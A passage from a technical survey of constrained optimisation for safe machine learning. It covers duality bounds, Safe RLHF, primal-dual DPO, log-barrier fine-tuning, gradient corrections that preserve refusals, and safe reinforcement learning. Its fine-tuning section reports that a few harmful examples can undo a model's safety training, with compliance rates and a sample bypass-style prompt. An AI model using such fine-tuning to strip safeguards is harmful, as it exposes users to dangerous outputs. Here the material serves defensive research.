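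- Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Prox-PEP*, sample weakly convex constraints and prove an average error bound that shrinks as T^(−1/4) after T rounds, so a bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.
- *MoSSP* (2026) cites a rate of ε⁻⁶ by Yang and colleagues for weakly convex constraints under a regularity condition.
- *Primal-Dual Halpern-PAGE Algorithm for Constrained Stochastic Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) claims ε⁻³ under a generalised MFCQ. That would be faster than Jia and Grimmer's ε⁻⁴ with exact gradients, so it presumably relies on smoothness that they do not assume.

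| Result | Constraints | Main assumptions | Constraint values | Work for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvurechensky and Staudigl | convex set, linear equations | start well inside | exact | ε⁻² |
| Jia and Grimmer | weakly convex | feasible start, strong MFCQ | exact | ε⁻⁴ |
| Zhu and Li | convex functions of smooth ones | feasible start, MFCQ near the feasible set | exact | ε⁻³ rounds |
| Yang and colleagues | weakly convex | regularity condition | sampled | ε⁻⁶ |
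| Usmanova and colleagues | smooth | start with slack, extended MFCQ, known bounds | sampled | ε⁻⁷, all models feasible with high probability |

For a large network, nobody can check whether a constraint qualification holds at every feasible point, so a developer who relies on these rates has to assume that it does.

Sampling can also lead a method to choose the wrong model, even if it solves the sampled problem exactly. Chamon and colleagues construct a choice between two models, A and B, with losses of 1/16 and 1/8. Both models satisfy two constraints, and A is exactly at the limit of each. In the sampled problem, A satisfies both constraints only if the average of some random numbers is exactly zero, because one constraint requires the average to be at most zero and the other requires it to be at least zero. This almost never happens, however large the sample, so the method selects B.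 Adding a small tolerance to both limits would fix this example.

### Whether learning problems are kinder

A trap in one dimension may have a way out in two. Replace x² in the trap's constraint with x² + y², so that

g(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² + 0.3x − 0.1.

The two valleys now join in a ring. At (0.960, 0) the constraint function is still 0.194 and its gradient is still zero, but it curves downwards in the y direction. After a slight nudge, descent on g follows the ring into the feasible set, entering where x is about 1/3. Large networks have many more parameters than they need, which may be why training so often avoids getting stuck at infeasible points like this one. The example shows how extra parameters can help but gives no estimate of how often they do.

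Near-duality results make a more precise case. A network's loss and constraints usually depend on its parameters only through its predictions. Elenter and colleagues therefore compare the training problem with one that chooses the prediction function directly, from a convex set of functions. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the predictions even though they are not convex in the parameters, so this second problem is convex. It has no duality gap if some function meets all the constraints with room to spare. A large network can imitate almost any function in the set, so its own gap should be small. If every such function is within a distance ν of some network, the gap is at most

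Mν(1 + Λ),

where M bounds how fast the losses change with the predictions and Λ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly stricter problem. With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 for Λ = 3 and 0.51 for Λ = 50. Constraints that are hard to satisfy have large multipliers, so the bound is weakest where developers need it most. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) adds an error for learning from N examples, on the order of √(log N/N). Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 reduces that error about eightfold, but a richer network, which lowers ν, also increases it.

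A small gap means that the dual problem predicts the best objective accurately. It does not mean that the model that comes out of training is feasible. Elenter and colleagues address this with a second bound, on how far the constraint values of a network that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers can be from those of the ideal function. The square of that distance is at most

2βMν(1 + Λ)(1 + √(β/m))²,

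where Λ is now the sum of those best multipliers, and β and m are upper and lower bounds on the curvature of the ideal problem's dual function. If M, β and m are all 1, Λ is 3 and ν is 0.01, the distance can be as large as 0.57, which is no help with a harm limit of 0.01. Bringing it down to 0.01 would require ν to be about 0.000003. Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that ν is generally hard to determine. Their result explains why large networks often end up close to feasible, but a developer cannot use it to certify one.

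Both bounds also concern the exact minimum of the Lagrangian. In the trap problem, ordinary descent can miss that minimum because it settles in whichever valley it starts in. The Lagrangian may be easier to minimise for large networks, but these theorems assume this without proving it.

Chamon and colleagues extend the zero-gap result to nonconvex losses under mild conditions. A single function can behave like one model on some prompts and like another on the rest, so it can reach averages that would otherwise require choosing between models at random. In the cosine problem, this would mean using x = 0 for half of the prompts and x = π/2 for the other half. The gap closes because a limit on the average permits such a split, so the result doesn't help a developer who is mainly concerned about the worst prompts.

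The other reply is that safety training seldom has to search for the feasible set, because it can begin with a model that is already safe. This avoids the NP-hard search and provides the feasible starting point that Jia and Grimmer, and Zhu and Li, assume. Entesari and Fazlyab's relative limit guarantees such a starting point.

The benefit of starting from a feasible point depends on the training method. In the trap problem, plain descent-ascent left the feasible set, while barriers, corrected steps and a large enough penalty kept training inside it. The methods that preserve feasibility also confine training to the connected piece of the feasible set where it began.

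A feasible starting model can also become infeasible when the requirements change. If the developer tightens the harm limit from 0.01 to 0.001, the old model may no longer meet it, and the developer would then have to search for a new one. Adding a requirement can have the same effect. A chatbot that refuses every request meets any limit on harm from its answers, but it completely fails Han's limit on needless refusals. Han also limits harmful help, which rules out a chatbot that answers everything. Neither chatbot is a feasible start, and having both does not show that a model meeting both limits exists or that gradient descent would find it.

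## Language models trained under safety constraints

Limits on a language model's behaviour are nonconvex in its parameters, so every failure of first-order methods on nonconvex constraints can occur here too. The problem would be convex if one could choose the probability of every answer directly. Most of the theory for language models assumes such direct choice, although training can only adjust the parameters.

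### The common formulation

Most researchers start from the chatbot problem and add a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

R is a learned helpfulness score and C is the score from a cost model. The trained model π assigns a probability to each answer, and the reference model π_ref is usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's, averaged over π's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Penalizing this divergence discourages odd answers that score well only because the learned scores are wrong. The penalty has a fixed weight β, so only harm has a stated limit.

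With free choice of probabilities, both averages are linear and the KL term is convex. For any multiplier λ, the best model then has a formula:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β).

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses an example with one prompt and two answers, a risky one with a reward of 1 and a safe one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives the risky answer 30% of the time, which is also the most the limit allows, and β is 0.05. With λ = 0, the formula makes the risky answer practically certain. With λ = 1, the penalty cancels the reward and the risky answer's share returns to 30%, which is the solution. But λ = 0.9 gives 76% and λ = 1.1 gives 5%. When β is small, a slightly wrong multiplier can therefore change the model's behaviour greatly, which is a good reason to adjust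 the multiplier during training.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues believe that their method, Safe RLHF, was the first to combine RLHF with the constraints of safe reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared three to six answers per prompt, which gave up to 15 pairs.

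The reward model R is trained on the assumption that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If R(a) is 2 higher than R(b), this probability is 88%. The cost model is trained in the same way on harm rankings, and also on the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Each label counts as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero, so a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of the label "unsafe".

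The language model then trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model's output probabilities. PPO maximises R − λC, and λ rises or falls with a moving average of the cost, as in plain descent-ascent.

Dai and colleagues ran the process three times, collecting new comparisons and training new score models in each round. From the second round, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded. The first cost model classified 95.6% of its test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, and the later two about 85%. For the third round, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* lists a starting multiplier of 1, a dual step size of 0.04 and a limit of −3 on the average cost, well below zero, the border between safe and unsafe.

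Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the third-round model, Beaver-v3. In human evaluations, Beaver-v3's Elo ratings were 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

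Ranking helpfulness and safety separately also made the data more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF trained on the single preferences notably improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

To test whether adjusting the multiplier helped, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's comparisons. A finer search might have found a better fixed weight, since a change of 0.1 was enough to change the outcome in the two-answer example. However, each trial requires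 a full reinforcement-learning run.

### Preference optimisation with a multiplier

Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best model at λ = 0 gives

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces the reward with the log-ratio and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, as if it were a reward model.

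A constraint complicates this because nobody has ranked answers by R − λC. People have ranked them by helpfulness and by harm separately. Yihan Du, Seo Taek Kong and R. Srikant, who wrote *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO*, solve the formula for the cost instead:

C(x, y) = (1/λ)·(R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) + a term that depends only on x.

They first train one model on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO and use its log-ratio as R. They then train a second model on the harm comparisons, using this expression as the cost. Training two models instead of three allowed most of their experiments to run on one 96-gigabyte processor, whereas Beaver-v3 needed eight with 80 gigabytes each.

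The full algorithm repeats the second stage K times. After each repetition, people label a sample of the new model's answers as safe or unsafe. The algorithm estimates the average cost from these labels and raises or lowers λ within a fixed range. At the end, it picks one of the K models at random.

Du and colleagues prove that the loss of performance and the violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors due to limited data. They assume that people's choices follow the σ rule and that some model, such as one that refuses harmful questions, stays strictly below the limit. The user must also know an upper bound related to the multiplier.

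The theorem provides little information about a real chatbot, because it treats the score of every possible answer to every prompt as a separate unknown. The error bound grows with the number of these unknowns, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^450 answers of 100 tokens. A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons during training and favours answers that the existing data cover poorly. Its guarantee no longer depends on how well the original data cover the possible answers, but it still depends on how many possible answers there are. Du and colleagues leave parameterised models, for which the problem can be nonconvex, to future work. Because the algorithm chooses the final model at random, users may also get one that violates the limit, as with Cotter and colleagues' mixtures.

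Most of the experiments depart from the algorithm by fixing λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes the method a fixed penalty. An adaptive version starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and continues for 20 steps, using a cost model from Dai and colleagues in place of human labels. Du and colleagues report that their methods beat all the others on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful. On the safety test prompts of Dai and colleagues, Beaver-v3 did better than both versions, but the adaptive version was significantly better than the model it started from.

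The reported scores for the safety prompts are hard to reconcile with the last claim. Harmlessness here is the negative of the average cost, so higher is better in both columns.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 3 | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

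As expected, a looser limit makes answers both more helpful and more harmful. But at the limit of 1.495 that Du and colleagues recommend, the adaptive version does much worse than fixed λ = 3 on both helpfulness and harm. Its average cost of 3.05 also exceeds the limit, although this may be partly because training and testing used different cost models. The results give some support to DPO as a way to trade helpfulness against harm with less compute, but they do not show that the method can keep the average cost within a stated limit.

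GPT-4's ratings of the same models show another measurement problem. The safer models also received higher helpfulness ratings. Du and colleagues suggest this happened because the test questions concern safety and GPT-4 tends to rate a safer model as more helpful. These ratings may therefore understate how much a constraint reduces ordinary helpfulness.

### Getting the last model to converge

A developer normally deploys the last model of a training run, not a random one. Li and colleagues point out that the usual alternating updates guarantee only that an average over the run converges, even with free choice of probabilities. Their optimistic primal-dual method works with predictions of the next model and multiplier. Each round has four updates:

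1. Predict the next model, using the multiplier predicted in the previous round.
2. Predict the next multiplier, using the model predicted in the previous round.
3. Return to the actual model and update it with the newly predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier with the newly predicted model.

The model therefore responds to where the multiplier is heading, which damps the swings between the two.

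Li and colleagues prove that, when the model can assign any probabilities to answers, an upper bound on the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor ρ < 1 in every round. The distance combines the squared error in the multipliers with the KL divergence between the solution and the current model. The proof assumes that some model meets every constraint with a margin, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every answer at least a minimum probability.

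For models with parameters, the proof shows only that the last model comes within some distance of the solution. It assumes that log-probabilities change gradually with the parameters and that each update lands close to an exact one. The remaining error accumulates over the rounds and can reach 2/(1 − ρ) times the error bound for one round, or 200 times if ρ = 0.99. The solution often lies exactly at the constraint's limit, so a model near it may still violate the constraint.

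In the two-answer example, with step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method converged and the standard one kept oscillating. A calculation near the solution shows that the standard method's swings grow by about 2% per round if it updates the model and the multiplier simultaneously, each using the other's old value. The swings shrink by about 1.5% per round if the second update uses the result of the first, as in the descent-ascent method described earlier. The example therefore shows a weakness of simultaneous updates more than of multiplier methods in general.

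The language-model experiment uses a simpler algorithm than the one the theorem covers. PPO trains the model as usual, and only the multiplier update is optimistic. It moves log λ in the direction 2g_t − g_(t−1), where g_t is the multiplier's gradient at round t. This equals g_t + (g_t − g_(t−1)), so the update is PI control on log λ, with κ equal to the dual step size. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's proof that PI control matches the augmented Lagrangian covers updates of λ itself, so it does not directly apply here.

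Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They report the results in plots, not tables, and the optimistic method ends with higher helpfulness and safety scores than the standard one. However, they chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate was about five times the value that Du and colleagues list for Beaver-v3, and their dual step size was more than twelve times the listed value. The experiment shows that optimistic updates tolerate large step sizes better than standard updates do, but it does not show that they improve on a well-tuned run.

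### L3Ms: log barriers in fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model in two stages. First it learns to imitate example answers, and then reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour, which can undo some of the first stage. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, merge the two. Their objective is the imitation loss, and their constraints set minimum average scores:

minimise L(θ) subject to E[bᵢ − rᵢ(x, y)] ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, k.

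L is the average negative log-probability per token of the example answers, rᵢ is a score such as harmlessness, and bᵢ is the lowest acceptable average of that score. Because L measures how well the model does its task, the method needs no KL term and no reference model in memory.

To enforce the constraints, Dhillon and colleagues add the extended log barrier of Kervadec and colleagues, divided by the number of constraints. The implied multiplier on constraint i is

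μ/(k·max(slackᵢ, μ²)).

With two constraints and μ = 0.1, a constraint with a slack of 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.1 and a violated one has a multiplier of 5. At μ = 0.01, the multipliers become 0.01 and 50. Lowering μ therefore puts more weight on violated constraints and almost none on those satisfied by a wide margin.

Dhillon and colleagues take one gradient step, multiply μ by a number slightly below 1, and repeat, whereas a classical barrier method would minimise the loss fully for each value of μ. Their constraints therefore tighten gradually with little extra computation. They acknowledge that this procedure has no convergence guarantee for language models.

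Stochastic training needed further changes. At each step, the program randomly chooses whether to use the gradient of the imitation loss or that of the constraints. It clips each gradient separately if it is too long, which keeps training stable but gives a very large multiplier less effect than the formula prescribes. To reduce noise, the program estimates the slack with a moving average over recent batches.

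In the first experiment, LLaMA-7B learned to follow instructions while keeping its average answer length within a range. Fine-tuning without constraints gave an average of 121.6 tokens and a loss of 0.805. All ten constrained models had averages within their ranges. For example, the model limited to between 75 and 87.5 tokens averaged 82.9. The constrained models' losses were between 0.804 and 0.811. Length is an easy test because a program can count tokens exactly.

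The second experiment set minimum average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, using two learned reward models. Dhillon and colleagues compared the barrier with a multiplier that adjusts during training:

| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss with multiplier | Loss with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

Both methods met the limits. The multiplier method exceeded the minimum scores by more than necessary, and Dhillon and colleagues attribute its higher loss to this. The differences in loss are at most 0.008, while the standard deviation of the loss across test examples was 0.3. They also found the multiplier method extremely sensitive to its learning rate, but they did not test PI control, which addresses that problem. The barrier method's clearest advantage is that it has no separate learning rate for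 a multiplier.

### Protecting safety during later fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. In this setting, training starts from a model that usually refuses dangerous requests, and the aim is to preserve that behavior.

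A simple defence is to mix a limited amount of safety data into the customer's data. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, this slowed the loss of safety but did not prevent it. They used Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples and measured how often the model complied with malicious instructions. The rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning. After five passes through the data, it was 95.5% without a defence and 25.4% with the safety examples. After 20 passes, it was 100% without a defence and 64.7% with them. With the best of the four existing defences, which concentrates on the first few tokens of each answer, the rate was 4.6% after five passes and 26.4% after 20.

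Zhang and colleagues instead correct the gradient of the customer's task. Their constraint function is the loss on a single safety example, which pairs the question "How can I bypass safety checks?" with a refusal. The correction prevents each step from raising this loss, to first order. This is the control barrier condition with α = 0, so the method tries to preserve safety but never requires it to improve.

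At each step, the program computes the task gradient from a batch of customer data and the safety gradient from the refusal. If their dot product is zero or positive, the task step does not raise the refusal loss to first order, so the program leaves the task gradient unchanged. If it is negative, the program arranges each layer's gradients as matrices, uses a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the safety gradient, and removes those directions from the task gradient. About ten directions per layer are enough, according to Zhang and colleagues.

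They chose this design after finding that safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions, while gradients for maths and code spread over many. The directions from one safety example also overlapped by more than 80% with those from a full batch.

The table shows the results after five passes. The first three columns of numbers show how often the model complied with malicious instructions, and the last two show its score on the task.

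| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Corrected | Task score, ordinary | Task score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | – | – |
| Llama, maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Mistral, harmful | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | – | – |
| Mistral, maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5 | 51.5 |
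| Mistral, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen, harmful | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | – | – |
| Qwen, maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen, code | 12.1% | 21.8% | 1.5% | 99.3 | 99.2 |

The correction kept compliance almost exactly at its starting level when the model was trained on harmful data. Compliance fell below that level in training on maths and code, possibly because the method keeps every task step that also favours refusal. Such a model might also refuse more harmless requests, which scores on maths and database queries would not show. The runs on harmful data were also very short, at about ten steps (five passes over 100 examples in batches of 64).

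The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Zhang and colleagues bound how much the safety loss can rise in each step, using the same curvature argument that applies to any finite step along a constraint. Their bound treats the corrected step as exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient, but the ten strongest directions contain only 85% to 90% of that gradient's squared length. They also argue that the correction hardly slows learning, assuming that the safety directions are random relative to the task gradient, but they found that the two gradients often oppose each other. Their analysis covers plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling of the gradient can partly undo a correction made beforehand.

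*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method for training a model to be safer while protecting its general abilities. The method computes loss gradients on several small batches of general tasks and removes any component of the safety gradient that lies in their span. To first order, the safety step then leaves each of those losses unchanged. This is stricter than limiting increases in the losses, because it also removes any part of the step that would have reduced them. To save time, the method recomputes the general-task gradients only once every several steps, so the protection becomes less accurate in between.

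*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) splits the model's weights into parts that matter for safety and parts that do not, and trains only the latter instead of correcting gradients one by one. This works only if other skills do not need the parts that safety depends on. Researchers dispute that assumption, and *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites a case study titled *Safety subspaces are not linearly distinct*.

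### What an average limit permits

Safe RLHF, primal-dual DPO, the optimistic method and L3Ms all limit an average over prompts, so they allow the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues describe. Even the limit of −3 listed for Beaver-v3 permits one answer in ten to have a cost of 15 if the rest have a cost of −5.

The way the cost model learns makes this worse. Its scores behave roughly like the log-odds that a person would call an answer unsafe. A cost of −5 corresponds to a 99.3% chance that a person would call the answer safe, and a cost of −10 raises this only to 99.995%. The second answer is hardly any safer, but its score is five points lower, which can offset a harmful answer elsewhere. Training can therefore lower the average cost by making safe answers score as even safer, or by exploiting the cost model's mistakes.

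Zhang and colleagues' correction does not rely on an average, but it protects the response to only one prompt. It works to the extent that the gradients for refusing that prompt share directions with the gradients for refusing others.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* mentions two more alternatives to a plain average, in addition to those from Entesari and Fazlyab and from Peng and colleagues. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

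Evidence at larger scales is also missing. The experiments with Safe RLHF, primal-dual DPO, the optimistic method, L3Ms and the correction of Zhang and colleagues all used models with seven or eight billion parameters, so they do not show whether the same multipliers, barriers or single safety examples would work on a frontier model.

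## Control policies kept safe while they learn

A robot that learns on real equipment acts on every intermediate version of its policy, the rule that picks its actions, whereas a chatbot can be kept from users until it is trained. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes an industrial robot arm that learns by trial and error to assemble a new product. Long before training ends, it could damage itself or the plant, or injure people working nearby. A controller that learns while it runs part of a power grid could do similar damage. Training in a simulator avoids the problem only as far as the simulator matches the machine. When a policy learns on the machine itself, every intermediate version has to meet the limits, so anytime feasibility matters more here than in any application discussed so far.

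### Rewards, costs and limits

Researchers usually describe such problems as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s, such as the position and speed of a robot, and the policy draws an action a with probability π(a|s). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Each step earns a reward R and incurs one or more costs cᵢ, and each cost has a limit dᵢ. The problem is to

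maximise E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i.

The sums cover the steps t = 0, …, T of one attempt at the task, called an episode. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. The policy depends on parameters θ, and each constraint function gᵢ(θ) is the policy's expected cumulative cost minus the limit on that cost, which is generally nonconvex in θ. The learner does not know the probabilities that govern the environment, so it must estimate the costs and their gradients by running episodes.

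### From expected cost to the probability of harm

A robot's owner usually wants to know how likely it is to hit something during an episode, which an average cost does not directly reveal. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) calls a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the system stays within a chosen set of safe states with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary cost limit can guarantee this if the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 in every safe one. An episode that ever leaves the safe set then has a discounted cost of at least γᵀ, the smallest weight on any step. Therefore

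γᵀ·P(ever leaving) ≤ E[Σₜ γᵗc(sₜ)],

and a limit of γᵀδ on the expected cost keeps the probability of leaving at or below δ. This is Markov's inequality again. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, build the limit into the cost, so that the constraint level becomes zero:

c(s) = 1 − 1_safe(s) − γᵀδ/Σₜγᵗ,

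where 1_safe is 1 in safe states and 0 elsewhere. (They print a plus sign before the last term, but the bound requires a minus.)

For example, if γ is 0.98 and T is 50, then γᵀ is 0.364. To keep the probability of leaving below 5%, the expected cost must be at most 0.0182. A policy that leaves only on the last step of an episode can do so in exactly 5% of episodes. But one that leaves at the start and stays out incurs a cost of 32.2 each time, so it can do this in only 0.06% of episodes. The limit is therefore safe but can be about 88 times stricter than the developer intended. Ending each episode at the first exit would reduce this factor to at most 2.7.

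*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead constrains the probability itself, using a Lagrange multiplier. The ideal version of its algorithm keeps training the policy before each multiplier update, while the practical version takes one policy step. In both versions, the multiplier still responds to violations with the usual delay.

### Trust regions and barriers

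Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to be nearly feasible. The obvious way to check a new policy is to run it, which is dangerous if it turns out to be unsafe. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), predicts the new policy's cost from episodes of the current policy π_k:

J(π) ≈ J(π_k) + E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ).

Here J is the expected cumulative cost, and the advantage A(s, a) is the extra cumulative cost of taking action a in state s instead of acting as π_k usually does. The average is over the states that π_k visits and the actions that the new policy takes in them. The prediction has an error because the new policy visits different states, and Achiam and colleagues bound this error by a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies.

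If an update adds the error bound to the predicted cost, every policy stays feasible as long as the first one is. However, the multiple is so large when γ is close to 1 that the steps become very small. CPO therefore drops the error term and instead caps the KL divergence at some radius r, which defines a trust region around the current policy. The cost may then exceed its limit by up to

√(2r)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

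where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.01, this is 1,400ε. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound gives no information unless ε is below about 0.07.

The practical algorithm departs further from the theory by replacing the objective and the constraint with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, as *TRC* (2023) explains. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the predicted cost has the right value and gradient at the current policy. The update is therefore correct to first order, but a finite step can still cross a curved boundary, especially since CPO may use up all the slack in one step. Mestres and colleagues say this approximation is why CPO can violate its constraints during training. The related method in *Absolute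 State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) faces the same difficulties. When no step in the trust region is feasible, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the constraint value. It also follows every update with a search that shortens the step to restore feasibility, though this search can be no more reliable than the cost estimates it uses.

Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO; Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) uses a logarithmic barrier instead. It adds μ·log(dᵢ − Jᵢ) for each constraint to the objective of PPO, which Safe RLHF also uses, and maximises the sum with an ordinary optimiser such as Adam. This is much simpler to program than CPO, which needs second derivatives. Liu and colleagues claim the usual accuracy bound of mμ, but their proof assumes that a point where the gradient is zero minimises the Lagrangian, which need not be true for a neural network.

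A finite step in IPO can take the policy past the safety limit, because IPO lacks the step-size rule that LB-SGD uses to preserve slack. IPO also has no rule for returning the policy to safety. *CSPO* (2026) nevertheless describes IPO's barrier as preventing the policy from crossing the limit.

### The robust safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues start from the safe gradient flow and add a quadratic term to its condition. The velocity ξ is the closest one to plain descent that satisfies

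αgᵢ + ∇gᵢ·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0 for every constraint i,

where β is positive and may vary with θ. This is Wang and Fazlyab's speed-dependent margin, with β/2 in place of w. Mestres and colleagues have only estimates of the constraint values, so they set the step size in advance instead of searching for it.

The permitted velocities for each constraint now form a ball instead of a half-space, and finding the closest one that lies in all the balls is a convex problem. At a feasible point where MFCQ holds, the answer is

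ξ = −(∇f + Σᵢuᵢ∇gᵢ)/(1 + βΣᵢuᵢ),

with weights uᵢ that are never negative. This is a step on the Lagrangian, shortened whenever a constraint pushes back. In the cosine problem with α = β = 1, the velocity at x = 0.4 falls from 0.120 to 0.113.

The extra term makes recovery from a violation harder. With one constraint, a permitted velocity exists only if ‖∇g‖² ≥ 2αβg. In the cosine problem, this condition fails for every x above 0.821, including x = 1.0, where the original correction still worked. Reducing β to 0.4 makes recovery from x = 1.0 possible again, but it can lower the largest step size guaranteed to be safe, which is the smaller of 1/α and β/L.

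If the functions are smooth and suitable constraint qualifications hold, the continuous flow never leaves the feasible set, and its bounded paths converge to KKT points. The learning algorithm, RSGF-RL, takes finite steps along this flow using estimated costs and gradients, and keeps the parameters θ bounded.

### How many episodes a safe update needs

A step shorter than the curvature bound permits leaves spare room, which can absorb errors in the estimates. If s is the estimated slack, the room is

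M = ((1 − αh)s + (h/2)(β − Lh)‖ξ‖²)/(1 + h‖ξ‖).

The next policy is feasible as long as the estimated cost and its gradient are each within M of their true values. M can be positive even when the current policy slightly violates its limit, in which case one step restores feasibility.

Suppose that all N episodes come from the current policy and that no episode's cumulative cost can exceed φ in size. The cost estimate is then accurate enough with probability at least 1 − p if

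N ≥ 2φ²·ln(2/p)/M².

A similar condition applies to the gradient, with an additional factor equal to the number of parameters. If both conditions hold, the next policy meets the constraint with probability at least 1 − 2p.

If the cost at each step is between −1 and 1, γ is 0.98 and T is 50, then φ is 32.2. For M = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the cost estimate alone needs about 906,000 episodes. Keeping all the policies in a run of 1,500 updates feasible with 95% confidence raises this to 2.4 million episodes per update. The confidence level matters less than M, since halving M quadruples the number of episodes needed. M also shrinks towards zero as the policy settles at a solution on the edge of the feasible set, so the guarantee requires the most episodes where training is supposed to end. These figures allow for the most variable costs possible, and a real task might need far fewer episodes.

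Reusing old episodes can reduce the number of new ones needed. The algorithm multiplies an old episode's cost by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's probability for each action taken. This keeps the estimate of the current policy's expected cost right on average, but the ratios compound. Over 51 actions, an episode's weight is 129 if the current policy is 10% more likely to take each action, and 0.005 if it is 10% less likely. Old episodes therefore help mainly when they come from recent, similar policies.

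The proofs assume that every policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, which keeps the ratios finite. Such a policy always has a small chance of taking a dangerous action.

Mestres and colleagues prove that the policies converge to KKT points with probability one if the step sizes shrink suitably, for instance as 1/i at update i, and the estimation errors go to zero. This generally requires more and more episodes per update to reduce the errors. They also assume that a permitted velocity exists at every update and that constraint qualifications hold inside and outside the feasible set.

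### Ranking constraints by priority

None of these methods says which constraint should give way when no step can respect them all. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LPPG-RL*, let the developer rank them, as in a car that must first avoid collisions, then stay in its lane, and only then regulate its speed. They treat each requirement as a task with its own reward and gradient gᵢ, where a higher reward is better. The update is the direction d closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked task that satisfies

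gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every task i.

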